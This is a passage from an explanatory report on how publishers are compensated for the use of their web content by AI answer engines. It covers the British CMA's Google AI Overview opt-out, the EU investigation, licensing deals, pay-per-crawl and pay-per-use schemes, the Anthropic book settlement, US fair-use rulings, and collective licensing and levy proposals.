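Some publishers and consumer groups told the CMA that sites could not afford to leave Google's AI answers, and asked it to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the new controls should strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google, because they can now withhold their pages from AI answers without leaving search. It wants to see first whether deals follow, and if they do not, it may bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". It repeated this in its press release, partly because Google had announced in May that it would build AI further into search.

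This reasoning works better for some publishers than for others. A publisher whose reporting Google cannot get elsewhere has gained bargaining power, but a recipe site that withdraws one of thousands of similar recipes has gained very little. Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its trial AI payment deals if they opt out of Overviews, according to Tobitt. If so, a publisher would have to give up the payment to use the bargaining power the CMA wanted it to have.

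Even a legal right to payment might not get publishers paid. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, pointed out to the CMA that an EU copyright directive had let publishers refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it. They proposed compulsory licensing instead. The CMA replied that copyright was a matter for the government's separate work on AI and creators.

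### The European Commission's case

The European Commission is examining similar complaints under ordinary competition law. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Independent Publishers Alliance told the Commission in 2025 that publishers were losing traffic, readers and revenue to AI Overviews, and that most of them could not opt out without disappearing from Google search. In December 2025 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms when it uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. It is also examining whether Google's access to this material puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

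The Commission has a harder task than the CMA, because it must prove that Google abused a dominant position. Such investigations have no legal deadline and can take years. This one was still open when the CMA published its decision in June 2026, and the CMA said it would take account of developments in the investigation.

Google's worldwide switch has since weakened part of the complaint, because European publishers can now leave the AI answers while staying in the ordinary results. The switch does not settle whether Google should pay for the pages it uses, or whether its access to them is unfair to other AI companies. Forrest told Digiday that he fears Brussels will copy the British opt-out and conclude that publishers need nothing more.

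## Licences, settlements and pay-per-crawl

Other AI companies have been buying licences from publishers since 2023, while Britain's regulator waits to see whether Google will pay. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies by July 2026. All three work for Cloudflare, which wants to run a market for such payments, but they write that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the advertising, referral and affiliate income that publishers have lost.

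### Licenses for large publishers

In a direct license, an AI company pays a publisher an agreed sum to use its articles. OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth about $250 million. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times about $20 million a year, and People Inc. gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, according to *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026). OpenAI has signed with about 35 publishers. Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders know only a few prices and very little about what the payments cover.

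AI companies had usually trained on a publisher's older articles before they signed, so many negotiations concern new articles and their use in live answers. A fast, reliable feed is worth paying for even when the text is free, and Wikimedia Enterprise makes its money by selling one. A license also spares the AI company a possible lawsuit. If courts decide that AI companies may copy without permission, publishers could still sell the feed but could no longer charge for protection from lawsuits.

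### Charging for each visit

A site too small to negotiate can charge crawlers automatically. Cloudflare began testing this in July 2025. As Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* explains, the owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses, for each crawler, whether to let it in free, charge it or block it. A crawler that must pay gets error code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. If it agrees to pay, it gets the page, and Cloudflare handles the billing.

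TollBit also charges bots for access to publishers' sites. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, said in the first half of 2026 that nearly 20 percent of its nearly 7,000 publisher sites had made money from bots, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. He said those sites made from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month. If the roughly 1,400 earning sites averaged $1,000 a month, they would make about $17 million a year between them, roughly what OpenAI pays People Inc.

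Pay-per-crawl has produced revenue for some sites, but there is little sign that it has done so on Cloudflare's much larger network. Neither of the company's two anniversary posts in July 2026 gives a figure for publishers' earnings. In one of them, *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". If a crawler fetches a page once and the page then appears in 5,000 answers, the site earns one cent at a rate of one cent per crawl, but five dollars at a tenth of a cent per answer.

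Cloudflare is moving to payment by use. On September 30, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a system in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's page, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The early partners are two search companies much smaller than Google. Ceramic.ai pays when a page appears in its results, and You.com lets AI agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it. As of July, Cloudflare had disclosed no prices for either arrangement, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. A separate service that charges agents for each request was still in a closed test in October, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026).

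A weakness of payment by use is that the AI company buying the content also counts the uses. A site can log a crawler's visits but cannot see the answers a chatbot gives in private. Publishers would need the right to audit the reports, or would have to trust companies that save money by reporting less.

Charging per crawl has a different problem, because AI companies are trying to crawl less. Conroy estimates that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots fetches pages that have not changed. If crawlers skipped those pages, a site that charged per crawl could lose half of its billable visits. Cloudflare's chief executive said in November 2026 that OpenAI pays for hints to its crawler about when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

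Microsoft runs its own marketplace for publishers' articles, which opened with eight invited publishers. Payment there also depends on use, but there is no public price list to compare with the direct deals.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies introduced in September 2025, is a free standard for telling crawlers a site's license terms. The site adds a line to its robots.txt file that points to a second file containing them. The terms can allow a use for free, ask for credit, or set a charge for each crawl or for each answer that draws on the page. The owner sets the price, but like the rest of robots.txt, it is only a request. When the group published version 1.0 in December 2025, no large AI developer had publicly agreed to honor the terms.

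### A settlement over pirated books

The biggest payment to writers so far came from a lawsuit that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, to be paid to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate websites. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to AP (2026). Judge William Alsup, the previous judge in the case, had found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring millions of them from pirate sites was not.

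The size of the sum reflects American law, which lets an owner who registered a work in time claim between $750 and $150,000 for it without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, the minimum would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum to avoid a small chance of a ruinous verdict.

Web writers will find the settlement hard to repeat. Few bloggers register their posts, and the Copyright Office did not create a simple way to register frequently updated news sites until 2024. Crawlers also normally copy pages from the sites that published them, which makes a piracy claim harder to bring. The settlement created no regular income, because it paid for past copying and did not license future training.

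### What courts have called fair

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, and the two that matter most in the AI cases are whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

Alsup's ruling was the first large win for a chatbot developer. Two days later, in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales. But Chhabria suggested that a better-prepared plaintiff might win by showing "market dilution", in which a model fills the market with works that compete with the originals without copying any of them. The spread of machine-written articles across the web would be relevant evidence for this claim.

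The publishers' best result came on September 29, 2026, when a unanimous appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes. These are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The use was not fair because Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. It was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

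Commentators disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Madigan, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, reads it as a warning to chatbot companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross's tool searched for court opinions and did not write text, so the decision doesn't settle the chatbot cases. Its reasoning may matter more for AI search than for general training, since an AI Overview of a how-to guide serves the same reader for the same purpose as the guide.

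Agarwal and Sen's experiment could become evidence on that point. They note that it has long mattered in copyright law whether a new use substitutes for the original, and a loss of nearly 40 percent of clicks is a measure of substitution. They do not claim that AI Overviews break the law.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of early November 2026, the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The most important case for web text is the New York lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and are waiting for a ruling on fair use. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The total could be much smaller,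 because the law counts a compilation as one work, and a court might treat a whole newspaper issue that way.

The federal government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organizations answered that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

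Publishers can point to existing licenses as proof of a market that free copying would destroy. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that companies sign licenses to get access or to avoid a lawsuit, and that neither motive proves a market for training rights in general. He allows that "lawful access" may count in some circumstances. If judges agree, a site that blocks a crawler would have a stronger claim against a company that gets in anyway.

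Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy web pages to analyze them by machine unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. A publisher in the EU that has not done so loses much of its power to negotiate payment.

### Fees against lost visits

Publishers seldom disclose both what a licence pays and what lost visits cost them. Reddit comes closest, and its licence with Google pays less than a tenth of the maximum it could be earning from logged-out visitors. For other companies, the best available comparison is between licence income and total revenue, taken here from their annual accounts.

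| Publisher | Buyer | Reported fee per year | Publisher's annual revenue | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $50 million | About $8.5 billion | 0.6% |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million | About $2.6 billion | 0.8% |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16 million | About $1 billion (digital only) | 1.6% |

News Corp's share looks small partly because the company also sells books and property listings. People Inc. is the more useful case, because it lost 70 percent of its Google search traffic in two years. Its OpenAI fee equals 1.6 percent of its digital revenue, so the fee would cover that loss only if search visits had been earning less than about 2.3 percent of digital revenue (1.6 divided by 0.7), and they almost certainly earned more. AI may not have caused the whole drop in traffic.

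Charges per bot visit would have to be high to make up for lost readers. The hypothetical page from the opening section earned one cent per human visit and lost 2,400 visits, or 24 dollars, to AI answers. That left 7,600 human visits. At TollBit's ratio of one bot visit for every 31 human visits, the page would also get about 245 bot visits. The publisher would have to charge almost 10 cents for each one to replace the 24 dollars, almost ten times what it earns from a human visit.

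A much smaller toll would keep the page worth writing. Its revenue had fallen only 4 dollars short of its cost, so 1.6 cents from each bot would be enough, or about 8 cents if only one bot in five paid. A toll could therefore save some pages without restoring the publisher's former income. Tolls, like opting out of Google's AI answers, work best for a site whose information is not available elsewhere.

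### Who is left out

Price reports that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, publishers in languages other than English and many specialist sites are largely absent from the licensing market. Deals go to well-known publishers with the lawyers to negotiate, and often to those most able to sue. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch argues that losing the excluded outlets would do the greatest civic harm.

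This would be hard to change even if both sides were willing. Sag points out that a single work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so negotiating a licence costs more than the work is worth. Developers can reduce that cost by dealing with large owners, but even the largest have too little text to train a model. By his calculation, The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

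Volunteers are in an even weaker position, because Reddit and Stack Overflow keep the fees for what their users wrote. Wikimedia Enterprise at least helps pay for the site its editors use.

Licensing could also concentrate the AI industry. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that information loses value as the world changes, so an AI company has to keep buying new material, which favors companies that can afford many contracts. It cites an experiment in which personalized news recommendations stopped improving clicks after a day and a half without fresh data. But that data was readers' click histories, which go stale much faster than most articles. The argument is stronger for news than for reference pages.

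Radsch describes a "double bind" in which AI products reduce visits to publishers' sites, leaving publishers in need of licence income that Google and Microsoft increasingly control too. Independent marketplaces are an alternative for now, but most are venture-backed startups that a large technology company could buy.

A license also does not bring readers back. Agarwal and Sen expect fees to offset some lost advertising revenue but not the other benefits of a visit, such as subscriptions. According to TollBit figures cited by Price, the click-through rate from chatbots fell during 2025 from 8.8 to 1.3 percent for publishers with agreements and from 0.8 to 0.27 percent for those without. Radsch concludes that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated". That is nearly right in absolute terms, but the licensed publishers still had almost five times the rate of the others. Some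 of that gap may exist because they are better known.

Charging crawlers could also close off pages that used to be free, because a site can charge only the crawlers it is able to block. This would quickly affect researchers. At one cent a page, the 5.1 million pages that Visokay's team studied would have cost $51,000. Cloudflare's system lets a site owner charge some crawlers and admit others free, so a newspaper could charge OpenAI and still admit the Internet Archive. But many owners have already blocked the Archive, so it is unclear whether they will bother to make such exceptions.

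Charging AI crawlers may still be better for human readers than not charging them, because a publisher that earns enough from crawlers can leave its articles open to people and has less reason to put up a paywall.

### Collective licenses, levies and free use

Collective licensing is the usual answer for owners too small to negotiate their own deals. Songwriters, for example, join a society that sells one licence for all their songs and divides the proceeds, so they don't have to negotiate with every radio station. RSL's founders set up a similar body for websites. A statutory licence goes further, because the law grants permission to every user and a regulator sets the fee. According to Radsch, a study for the European Parliament recommends a statutory licence for AI training. She prefers a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. A committee of Britain's House of Lords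 instead wants AI companies to have to get permission first.

Dividing licence fees by volume of text would give writers almost nothing. If AI companies paid $1 billion for the 15 trillion tokens in Sag's example, a 1,000-word article would earn about nine cents. A year of The New York Times would earn about $3,200, compared with the $20 million that Amazon reportedly pays. The gap suggests that Amazon is paying for things such as reliability and current news rather than for the newspaper's share of a training set. A collective licence would help journalists only if it paid for articles that appear in answers, which again raises the question of who would count those uses.

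A levy avoids the need to count individual uses. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since 1965 because people use it to copy music at home. Collecting societies pass the money to authors. Some advocates of open knowledge want a similar charge on commercial AI services, with part of the proceeds going to projects such as Wikipedia. A levy of 1 percent would raise $10 million on every billion dollars of revenue, and it could pay for work that nobody can sell. But someone has to decide who deserves the money, and if they favor established institutions, a hobbyist's site on an obscure subject would get no more from a levy than from a license.

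RSL's founders and Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the licenses Wikipedia uses, added an option that lets noncommercial sites ask AI companies for a voluntary contribution instead of charging them.

The first argument for free use is that copyright protects the way a writer expresses something, not the facts, and a model that learns from a million pages usually repeats none of them. If every developer had to license its training text, only the richest could build models, and researchers and makers of open models would be shut out. Sag adds that copyright is a poor tool for a harm as diffuse as market dilution because it gives rights to individuals. Many people who write for the web also want others to reuse their work. A fee would not make a Wikipedia editor write more, and it might discourage someone who volunteers because the result is free to all.

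The argument is much weaker for writing that has to pay for itself, such as local news, because free use serves readers only until the publisher stops producing it. Sag accepts part of this. He opposes licences for training, but thinks there is a plausible case for licensing when a system fetches a page and quotes or closely paraphrases it in an answer.
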